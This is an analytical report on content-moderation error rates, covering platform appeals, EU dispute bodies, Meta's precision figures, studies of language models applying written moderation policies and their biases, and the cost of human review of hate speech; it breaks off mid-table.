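Suppose that two platforms each have a million harmless posts and automatically remove everything their classifiers flag. Each removes 5,000 posts that break its rules. Platform A has an accurate classifier, a prominent appeal button and careful reviewers. Platform B has a poor classifier, a hidden appeal form and hurried reviewers who uphold half of the wrongful removals they review. Neither platform's reviewers restore any rule-breaking posts. All the figures are invented.

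| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Appeals about harmless posts | 300 | 400 |
| Appeals about rule-breaking posts | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless posts restored | 270 | 200 |
| Reversal rate | 68% | 33% |

Platform B removes 20 times as many harmless posts but has half the reversal rate. The reason is clear from the formula:

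reversal rate = harmless posts restored ÷ all appeals

On Platform A, 30% of users whose posts were wrongly removed appealed, compared with 2% on Platform B. The 19,600 such users on Platform B who did not appeal do not affect its reversal rate.

Real platforms could differ in the same ways. When YouTube relied more on software in 2020, uploaders appealed only about 3% of removals. People who know they broke a rule may not bother to appeal, which would raise the reversal rate. But people who don't understand the rule or don't expect a fair hearing may also give up, which could lower it. In the wampum belt case, Meta's second reviewer upheld the mistake, so the appeal would have counted in Meta's favour.

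*Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives Meta's own estimate that wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. A reversal rate of 30% or 40% would not contradict that estimate.

The error rates that Article 15 requires could be more informative, depending on how companies calculate them. To estimate a false positive rate, a company would need people to check a random sample of harmless posts, including those whose authors never complained. If it only counts automated decisions that it later reversed, the published rate misses the same errors as the appeals data. *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the reports also include too little detail about the kinds of content platforms restrict to show how the law affects free speech.

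### Disputes outside the platform

Very few people go further than the internal complaint. In the second half of 2025, users submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that the largest platforms decided. Of the disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

That figure is a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong, because many of these rulings may be default decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default, without seeing it. Users won 88% of all decisions, but 59% of those in which the Centre could review the content.

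The results also differed by type of dispute:

| Dispute | Cases with content reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Post removed, any rule | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Post left up after a report of hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

On hate speech, the Centre disagreed with 35 removals and with 1,006 decisions to leave a post up. An appeals system can therefore lead platforms to remove more speech overall, even if it also corrects wrongful removals. These counts don't measure how often platforms make each kind of mistake, because the individuals and organisations that submit disputes choose which posts to contest.

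TikTok had suspended the account of a user in Romania for hate speech, but when the Centre saw the post responsible, it found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the decision. Such outcomes are hard to count because platforms do not consistently tell the Centre whether they have followed its rulings. The Centre's decisions took 65 days on average.

The Centre started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. That grant could call the Centre's independence from Meta into question, but its figures give little sign that it favours the company. It overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed and 47% of those on Instagram, compared with 49% on TikTok.

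### Cost, speed and abuse

Platforms object to paying for disputes that they win. All eleven certified bodies are currently free for users, and the platform pays whatever the outcome. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) make the platforms' case, arguing that this arrangement rewards quantity over quality. Their organisation, the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, runs a working group of platforms on the subject.

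They rely partly on a laboratory experiment from 2018 and 2019, in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a game that imitated content moderation. The platform's decisions were more accurate when users could take a dispute to an outside body. But users in the game had to pay a significant fee, which they got back only if they won, and the platform had to obey the ruling. The European Commission's first draft of the DSA used a similar fee. The final Act made rulings non-binding and allowed only a nominal fee for users, which competition between the dispute bodies has since reduced to zero.

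The experiment is therefore little evidence that the present system makes platforms more accurate. It also doesn't show that bringing back fees would help, because users have less reason to pay for a ruling that a platform can ignore. A fee might discourage weak complaints, but it would also discourage people with a good case and little money. Hungary's regulator abolished its fee of about 10 euros in March 2026 to make the process more accessible.

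Abuse of complaints seems to be a problem, at least by the platforms' count. Article 23 lets them temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. YouTube did so 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025, when it decided about 7 million complaints. YouTube may receive many unfounded complaints, which would also help explain its low reversal rate, or it may be too quick to call complaints unfounded. People outside the company can't tell which from the published counts, because they can't read the complaints.

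The default decisions are harder to blame on users, because the Centre had already checked that those disputes were eligible. In some cases, platforms replied that they could not find the content. An external study summarised in the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026) found several problems, including with the exchange of case information, fees, and whether platforms carry out decisions. It concluded that the system works but needs clearer rules and better cooperation.

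### Whether reasons and appeals change anything for users

In Jhaver and colleagues' survey of Reddit users, people who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair. A separate study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from bots seemed to work about as well as those from human moderators.

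This is encouraging for large platforms, which could not write millions of explanations by hand. But Reddit's moderators chose when to explain a removal, so the users who received explanations may have differed from those who didn't. As in the study of deleted Facebook comments, fewer later removals could also reflect self-censorship.

The evidence on appeals is less encouraging. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment that tested several designs for an appeals process. None of the designs made people see the moderation system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than a system with no appeal. Many participants objected to the use of automation or to inconsistent enforcement, which an appeal about one post can't change. An appeal can still correct a mistake, even if the user continues to distrust the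 platform.

### Asking for error rates

Civil-society groups want appeals to expose faults in the whole moderation system. In 2018, a group of organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, asking companies to report how many posts and accounts they act on, notify the people affected, and offer a meaningful appeal. The 2021 revision added that companies should disclose how accurate their automated moderation is, including how accuracy differs between languages and types of content.

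EFF's position has changed as automation has spread. *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* (York and McSherry, 2020) responded to the removal of human reviewers during the pandemic. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) accepted that automated moderation would not be temporary and called for accountability to keep pace with it. It opens with a statistic about errors in Meta's detection of terrorist content, which became public because the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal documents. The DSA's reporting rules are meant to make such leaks less necessary, but published averages cannot replace access to a sample of decisions that outsiders can check.

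In the United States, no general federal law gives users a right to reasons or an appeal, so someone whose harmless post is removed must usually rely on whatever appeal the company chooses to offer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over the posts they remove. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and gives platforms some protection for their choices about what to publish. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that required large platforms to explain removals, and Texas also required an appeals process. Trade groups for the platforms sued, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts.

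## From 2023: language models that apply a written policy

A successful appeal restores one post but doesn't stop an ordinary classifier from removing similar harmless posts. To correct the classifier, developers must collect or relabel examples and retrain it. Since 2023, some developers have instead given a large language model the platform's written rule along with each post, and the model returns a decision. If the decisions are wrong because the rule is unclear, the developers can edit the rule.

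### A rule instead of examples

An ordinary classifier never receives the rule it enforces. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the rule from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common. Suppose a platform that bans slurs decides to permit reclaimed ones. Annotators must review the training posts that contain slurs and relabel some of them, and developers must then retrain the classifier. If the platform uses a language model instead, someone adds a sentence to the written policy, such as "A slur does not break this rule if the author uses it about their own group without hostility", and the change applies from the next post.

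The method gets its name from *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team at Spotify, the music streaming company. A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model.

OpenAI had proposed a version of it two years earlier in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023). Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of posts, then GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, labels the same posts using only the rule. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels, check whether the rule's wording is ambiguous, and clarify it. They repeat this until they are satisfied. Researchers refine guidelines with human annotators in much the same way, but OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 cut the process from months to hours.

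For large volumes of posts, OpenAI suggested training a smaller model on labels from GPT-4 instead of human annotators. The smaller model would be an ordinary classifier, so any change to the rule would require retraining it. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4's judgements could be biased and that people should monitor them. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did better than moderators with light training but worse than experienced ones.

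In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. Each takes a policy and a post and returns a decision with its reasoning. The developer chooses the policy, which might cover hate speech, fake product reviews or cheating in video games. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

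### The case for the method, and its costs

The best argument for policy prompts is that the model applies the written rule instead of annotators' opinions. Developers can write exceptions for counter-speech or reclaimed slurs into the prompt without finding thousands of examples of each.

The model can also give reasons, which Meta's reviewers had not recorded in the wampum belt case. A written reason lets someone check the decision against the policy. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented material and may not reflect the policy they received. A plausible reason is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the policy.

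A prompt can also include context that moderators and annotators have often lacked, such as the post a reply answers, notes on a dialect, or the author's own explanation.

In OpenAI's hardest test, a model received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model managed this for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. A model that is right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies gets all five right only 47% of the time, so a low score on this test can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. But the score does not separate harmless texts that a model flagged from harmful ones that it missed.

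OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than a language model that applies a written policy. Using such a model to check every post on a large platform would also take too much time and computing power. In some areas, the company first runs a small, fast classifier and passes only the posts it selects to the slower model. On a social network, this arrangement would give harmless posts a second check before removal. The fast classifier's biases would still cause some people's harmless posts to be selected more often, so those people would also have more posts wrongly removed when the slower model made mistakes.

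### The same policy in different words

Reformatting a written policy may change a language model's decisions, even though human moderators would hardly notice the difference. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. Moderators had labelled each request as harmless or as breaking a particular rule, such as the one on hate or self-harm. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the same policy in several styles.

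A version of the policy with sections and bullet points produced the most accurate decisions, and a wordy version the least accurate. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter sentences, were almost equally accurate on average (78.9% and 79.0%) but led to different decisions on some requests. Some of these differences may be variation between runs, and newer models may be less sensitive to such changes. Adding facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy on average, though not equally for every rule.

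When a model wrongly flags a post, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several phrasings before choosing one, and recording every change and the reason for it. They also worry that platforms will come to prefer simple rules that models apply reliably over fairer ones that depend on context.

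Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that a model also follows instructions from the company that developed it, which normally take priority over the platform's policy and which the platform may not know. They also point out that volunteer moderators learn about their community by applying its rules, and would lose some of that knowledge if a model took over. The paper makes an argument about governance and reports no experiment, but it identifies a limit of the claim that prompts make rules explicit, since users who can read a platform's published policy may be unable to read everything else that influences the decision.

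### What HateCheck found in older classifiers

To compare the new models with older ones, researchers need the kinds of harmless posts that filters wrongly flag. *HateCheck* includes such posts among its 29 groups, each of which tests one ability. Eighteen groups contain different forms of hate, and eleven contain harmless posts that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

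The team chose the groups after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Most of the employees had been targets of online hate, and several raised the problem of counter-speech. The team then wrote the posts, many from templates that name each of seven groups in turn. Five trained annotators checked each post, and their agreement was 0.93, partly because the team had left out subjects on which people disagree, such as humour. The final set has 3,728 posts.

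The team tested two classifiers based on BERT and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the share of harmless posts that each wrongly flagged.

| Type of harmless post | BERT, first | BERT, second | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Praise ("I love [group]") | 78% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
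| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
| Swearing without a target | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

SiftNinja's low figures are weak evidence of accuracy, because it also missed 92% of posts such as "I hate [group]". It still flagged most posts with reclaimed slurs. The other three seem to have flagged hateful phrases even when the rest of the sentence rejected them.

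### Four language models on the same test

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent Chinese language models on *HateCheck* in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful posts and the share of harmless posts classified correctly, was between 0.953 and 0.966.

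MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 counter-speech posts that quoted hate (16%), compared with 84% for Perspective. Its explanations for those 27 errors often described the author as quoting a phrase to challenge it, but still labeled the phrase hateful.

A balanced accuracy of 0.966 would still not justify automatic deletion. If a model misclassified 3.4% of hateful posts and 3.4% of harmless ones, only about 8% of the posts it flagged would be hateful at Twitter's base rate of 0.29%. The false positive rate on ordinary posts would probably be lower, since the test posts are deliberately difficult. However, the test has been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of the posts, which could inflate their scores.

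At first sight, the models also seemed to treat groups unequally. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless posts about Black people but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. The comparison is misleading, though, because the test posts differ between groups. Reclaimed slurs, for instance, appear for only some of them. Wang and Song therefore repeated the analysis with 421 templates that are identical for all seven groups except for the group's name, and calculated:

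excess error for a group = average over all templates of (error for that group − average error for the other six)

If a model misclassifies a template's sentence only when it names women, that template adds 100 percentage points to the average for women and subtracts about 17 from the average for every other group.

Most of the gaps in false positives disappeared. GLM's false-positive rate was 3.6 points higher for posts about Black people, though the margin of error extended almost to zero. Eight of its 13 false positives on those posts involved reclaimed slurs. Naming a group, which had misled Perspective's early models, made little difference to these four models.

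Language models still missed hate against some groups more often than others. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but flagged the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch more misogyny would also flag more harmless posts.

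Wang and Song had given the models only the labels "hateful" and "non-hateful". When they added *HateCheck*'s definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the excess for women fell slightly, to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but these changes may be due to chance. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants, on the grounds that the definition does not mention them. In this one case, omitting a group from the definition had more effect than including one. If this holds more widely, it may be easier to use a prompt to add exceptions that protect harmless speech than to extend protection to another group.

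All four models made the same mistake on 26 posts, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Twenty-four of these posts abused an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage", and the models labeled them hate speech. Davidson and colleagues had tried to separate insults from hate speech in 2017, but a platform that bans only hate speech would still remove too much if it relied on these models' default definition of it.

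### The word "you"

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a bias in real conversations that a test built around group names would not reveal. They used 1.25 million news comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments collection. Annotators, usually four per comment, had read each comment on its own. Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had called it toxic, which was the case for 7.6% of the comments.

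The researchers gave the annotators' question and definitions to Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, and to its sibling Sonnet 5.5. They then took the non-toxic comments and counted second-person words such as "you", "your" and "yourself". For comparison, they scored Detoxify and a single annotator picked at random, whom they judged against the other annotators' majority. These are the false positive rates:

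| | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 52% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
| Single annotator | 6% | 10% |

Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments of similar length, it still wrongly flagged those with more uses of "you" more often, so length does not explain the pattern. Even among comments that no annotator had marked as toxic or insulting, Haiku's false positive rate rose from 8% for those without a "you" to 43% for those with four or more. This makes it less likely that comments addressing someone were ruder in ways the annotators missed.

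Yue and Vance tested whether the word "you" itself was responsible by replacing it with "they" or "them", changing words like "your" to match, and running the models again. They also made the reverse change in comments that had "they". The table shows how often Haiku flagged comments that fewer than a fifth of annotators had called toxic.

| Change | Position in the conversation | Before | After |
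|---|---|---|---|
| "You" to "they" | Opening comment | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| "You" to "they" | Reply, two or more levels down | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| "They" to "you" | Opening comment | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| "They" to "you" | Reply, two or more levels down | 9.8% | 14.6% |

The pronoun clearly affects Haiku's decisions but explains only part of the gap. Non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words were flagged about 39 percentage points more often than those with none, and the replacement lowered their flag rate by 12 points. The rest of the gap presumably comes from things that accompany direct address, such as disagreement.

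Replacing "you" can also change what a comment means. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" and cleared the version with "they". No annotator had called the original toxic, but many readers would see it as an insult to the person addressed, and the new version doesn't insult that person. Nobody relabelled the edited comments. Yue and Vance's second version of the test partly addresses this problem. They had Sonnet paraphrase comments with the same tone and politeness, either keeping "you" or using the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person.

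Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, three times as many as the annotators did. On a sample of about 61,000 comments, it caught 65% of the toxic ones and flagged 19% of the others, so only about 22% of its flags were correct by the annotators' standard. To flag fewer comments, Yue and Vance had Haiku rate each comment in the sample from 0 to 100, using Perspective's definition of toxicity, and flagged only the highest-rated 7.5%.

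Raising the threshold reduces the number of mistakes but does not spread them more evenly. Suppose a "you" adds ten points to one of two equally harmless comments. A threshold of 50 flags that comment if it scores 55, but not the other at 45. A threshold of 70 flags neither, but it creates the same problem for a pair that scores 75 and 65. In the study, Haiku with the higher threshold still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words 5.1 times as often as those with none. The ratio was between 3.3 and 5.1 for all seven language models in the study, five of which were open models from other developers. Detoxify's ratio was 3.2, so the bias is older than language models, but it adds far more false positives when Haiku is used at its own threshold.

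The bias particularly affects people having a conversation. Only 23% of non-toxic opening comments contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of replies six or more levels down. With each level of reply, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points in the annotators' labels but rises by 0.93 points in Haiku's. Replacing "you" removed about two-thirds of this distortion.

When Yue and Vance showed Haiku the previous comment, its distortion among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though the context should have helped it tell that "you" simply referred to that comment's author. Where both comments addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of non-toxic replies at the first level and 50% at the fifth or deeper. Replacing the pronouns in both comments lowered these figures only to 30% and 41%, so Haiku was also reacting to something else about the exchange. Context does seem to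 help people. When other annotators relabelled 9,903 of the replies with the previous comment in view, they called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% in the original labels.

The distortion grew by 0.26 points per level when the researchers told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and by 0.83 when they let the model reason at length first. These figures measure how errors change with depth, so they do not show whether the total number of false positives rose.

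The models in this experiment answered a broad question about toxicity rather than judging whether a comment broke a platform's rule. A narrower question made a large difference. Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on Reddit and Gab conversations that annotators had labelled for hate speech.

| Haiku on comments that are not hate speech | Asked about toxicity | Asked about hate speech |
|---|---|---|
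| Flagged, Reddit | 33.1% | 5.8% |
| Flagged, Gab | 37.5% | 12.6% |
| Extra flags on comments with "you", Reddit | 23.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Extra flags on comments with "you", Gab | 28.4 points | 5.9 points |

Some of the flags in the first column are correct, since a comment can be toxic without being hate speech. Even so, the results are good evidence for giving a model a specific rule. The narrower question removed most of the extra flags on comments with "you", though some remained on both sites.

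### Identical sentences, different systems

Two platforms with the same policy may remove different posts if they use different models. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems using more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. They combined each group's name with the same hateful, neutral and positive phrases, so that any difference in scores between groups had to come from the name. The table shows six systems' average scores, from 0 to 1, for identical hateful sentences about two of the groups.

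| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Differences within a column may only mean that the systems use the scale differently. For example, Mistral's service flags sentences that score above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. But a difference in scale can't explain why OpenAI's service gave the lowest scores for one group and the second-highest for the other. OpenAI's service seems to distinguish between religious and political groups much more than the other systems do. Many hate speech rules also make that distinction, so its scores may be right for some platforms but not others.

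The systems also scored sentences such as "All [slur] are great people" differently. When the slur was one for Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. People might reasonably disagree about such sentences, but a platform could specify in its policy how to treat them. Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to measure how each one scored it without one. A shared policy might have brought the scores closer together. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models' scores may differ less.

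### Which errors have shrunk

The clearest improvement is in how systems treat identity terms. Most of the systems that Fasching and Lelkes tested gave positive sentences without slurs average hate scores below 0.02. The two exceptions, Perspective and Mistral's service, averaged around 0.1, partly because they scored praise of white nationalists as hateful. Counter-speech is also less likely to be wrongly flagged than before, at least in short test sentences where the author's disapproval is obvious.

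Reclaimed slurs remain a problem, and written policies have helped less than their supporters hoped. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general language models and four systems built for moderation on the posts that Chance and colleagues' annotators had labelled. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt could be adjusted, and giving them explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. A longer policy may not be enough either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave models Bluesky's full moderation policy, about 3,000 words including its reasons and enforcement details, and the models still fell short.

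Much less is known about African American English, since none of *HateCheck*'s 29 groups of posts tests dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best models for recognising emotions wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in texts with many features of the dialect. Recognising emotions is a different task from moderation, but a model that mistakes a friendly post for an angry one may well flag it too.

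Sensitivity to a prompt's wording is a new problem, because older classifiers had no prompt. Older classifiers also differed from one another in their decisions, but this inconsistency matters more when a platform can replace its model as easily as its policy. A new model may remove different posts even if the policy's wording stays the same, so developers need to repeat their tests on harmless posts whenever they change the model or the policy.

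## From 2025: whether a person or a model makes the final decision

Even with a carefully worded policy, a language model flags some harmless posts, so a platform must decide whether to leave more of the doubtful posts up, have people check them, or let the model's decision stand. Meta chose to remove less in 2025 and began to replace reviewers with language models in 2026. The audit of Twitter by Tonneau and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on having people check posts that a model has ranked.

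### Meta removes less

Meta's January 2025 change went further than raising a threshold. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta still searched automatically for illegal content and severe violations, but relied more on users to report less severe ones before it acted. Meta (2026) later gave terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams as examples of severe content, but did not include hate speech.

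Meta justified the change by citing its own mistakes. In December 2024 it removed millions of posts every day, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. The estimate excluded large spam attacks.

To reduce mistakes in the United States, Meta switched off automated systems that made too many while it worked on improving them. It raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Meta reported that mistakes halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the fall at more than 75%.

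A platform can make fewer mistakes just by removing fewer posts, even if its filters are no more accurate. If it removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and then halves its removals without improving its filters, it will make 75 mistakes instead of 150, but its precision will still be 85%. Meta's removals did fall sharply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million posts for hateful content at the start of 2025, the fewest since 2018, compared with 22.5 million in the spring of 2020. Spam removals halved in a single quarter, from 730 million to 366 million.

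SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, argued, probably correctly, that the numbers looked better partly because Meta was checking for fewer violations. Someone whose harmless post stays up benefits whether the filter has become more accurate or has just been switched off. But switching it off also leaves abuse up, which harms the people who see it or are targeted by it.

Some harmful content did become more common. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose much more over the following year and a half:

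| Quarter | Violent content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affect how they label samples |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
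| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share roughly tripled, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to say how much of the rise came from removing less.

Meta reported no comparable rise in hate speech. But it had also loosened its rule on hateful conduct in January 2025, and EFF condemned the company for allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. The reported figure could therefore stay steady even if posts that the old rule banned became more common.

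### One removal in ten

At the end of 2025, Meta began to publish its worldwide precision, the share of its removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for July to September, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram for the end of the first half of 2026.

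At this scale, one in ten amounts to millions of posts. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram from July to September 2025, well over half a million a day in total. The number can also jump without a change in policy. Meta says a bug briefly more than doubled it in the last quarter of 2025.

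Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the method, in which people reread a sample of removed posts and label whether each one broke the rules. Sometimes two people label the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. This is much better evidence than a reversal rate because the sample includes posts whose authors never appealed. Meta acknowledges that these reviewers also make mistakes and that the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement actions.

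The bigger weakness is that Meta publishes only one precision figure for each platform. It samples posts in several languages but does not report precision by language, by rule or for posts about particular groups. Hateful conduct accounted for only about 4% of the posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. If the worldwide share is similar, overall precision could be 91% even if half of all removals for hateful conduct were wrong, as long as precision was about 93% for everything else.

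### Half of all hate in the top 3.2% of scores

A platform that wants to find more hate speech without removing more harmless posts can have a model choose which posts human moderators review. Tonneau and colleagues tested this approach on tweets from one day in September 2022. For each of eight languages and four countries where English was Twitter's main language, they drew 30,000 tweets at random. They drew another 15,000 for each, giving a higher chance to tweets with more likes, replies, retweets and quotes in their first ten minutes.

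Three native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 tweets. Their agreement was moderate (0.50), so the lead researcher also checked every tweet that at least one of them had marked as hateful. The team estimated that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in the eight languages that day. A typical user who saw tweets in chronological order would have seen a hateful one about every two days.

Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hateful tweets, the difference was between 0.2 and 2.8 points, depending on the statistical model. Tweets that called for violence against a group seemed about as likely to have disappeared as other hateful tweets, though the sample was small.

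Users had probably deleted some of the missing tweets themselves. Twitter was certainly responsible only for those lost because it suspended the user's account, which made up 8.6% of the hateful tweets. It therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets, not counting any it took down in the first ten minutes.

The team then tested how well software could find the hateful tweets. For each language they ran the five most downloaded open classifiers, plus Perspective and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model released after the tweets were collected. As in *HateDay*, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language, mainly because of tweets that were offensive but not hateful. GPT-5.1 found much of the hate but flagged so many other tweets that its precision was very low.

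The same classifiers were far more useful for triage. The 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores contained about half of all hateful tweets. In a million tweets, those top 32,000 would include about 1,450 hateful ones, or about one in every 22 that a reviewer read.

### What human review would cost

To find out how many reviewers this would take, the team simulated the process. The program ranks tweets by a combination of their hate score and their engagement in the first ten minutes, so that moderators start with the tweets that could do the most harm. Each moderator works eight hours a day and reads 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Three moderators judge each tweet independently. The share of tweets that they can cover is:

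share reviewed = (moderators × 8 × 100) ÷ (3 × tweets per day)

With 1,000 moderators, a platform could review about 267,000 tweets a day. The paper's figures imply roughly 1.3 million original tweets a day in German and 50 million in English, so the same staff could review about a fifth of the German tweets but only 0.5% of the English ones. Preventing a similar share of exposure took at least ten times as many moderators in Arabic as in German, partly because the classifiers ranked Arabic tweets less well.

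The company's earliest published counts of moderators by language date from late 2023, after heavy job cuts. The team assumed that 31% of those moderators worked on hate speech, matching hate speech's share of the company's manual decisions. With that many people, the process would prevent only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Engagement would fall meaningfully in English, French and German, while hateful tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would go practically unmoderated.

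Preventing 80% would cost much more, but not an impossible amount:

| Tweets covered | Yearly cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Largest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| English, worldwide | 1.3% of revenue, about $66 million | 10% of revenue (UK) |
| German | $21 million | €50 million (Germany, at the time) |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue, about $400 million | – |

At the assumed wage of $20 an hour, $66 million would pay for roughly 1,130 moderators every day of the year. They would read less than 1% of English tweets, but this can prevent most of the exposure because a small number of tweets attract most of the attention.

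Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. The figures support this for Twitter in 2022, but the simulation uses text from a single day and assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears. The comparison with fines is also of little use to a company unless regulators impose them. Hate speech in German disappeared no more often than hate speech in other languages, although only Germany threatened fines for failing to remove it.

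### Why three reviewers are better than one

The simulation measures how much exposure to hate the reviewers would prevent, but not how many harmless tweets they would remove by mistake. That number depends on how careful the reviewers are and how many of them judge each tweet.

Suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly condemn 5% of the others. These rates are invented. Applied to the 32,000 highest-scoring tweets out of a million, they give the following results:

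| Who decides | Hateful tweets removed | Other tweets removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
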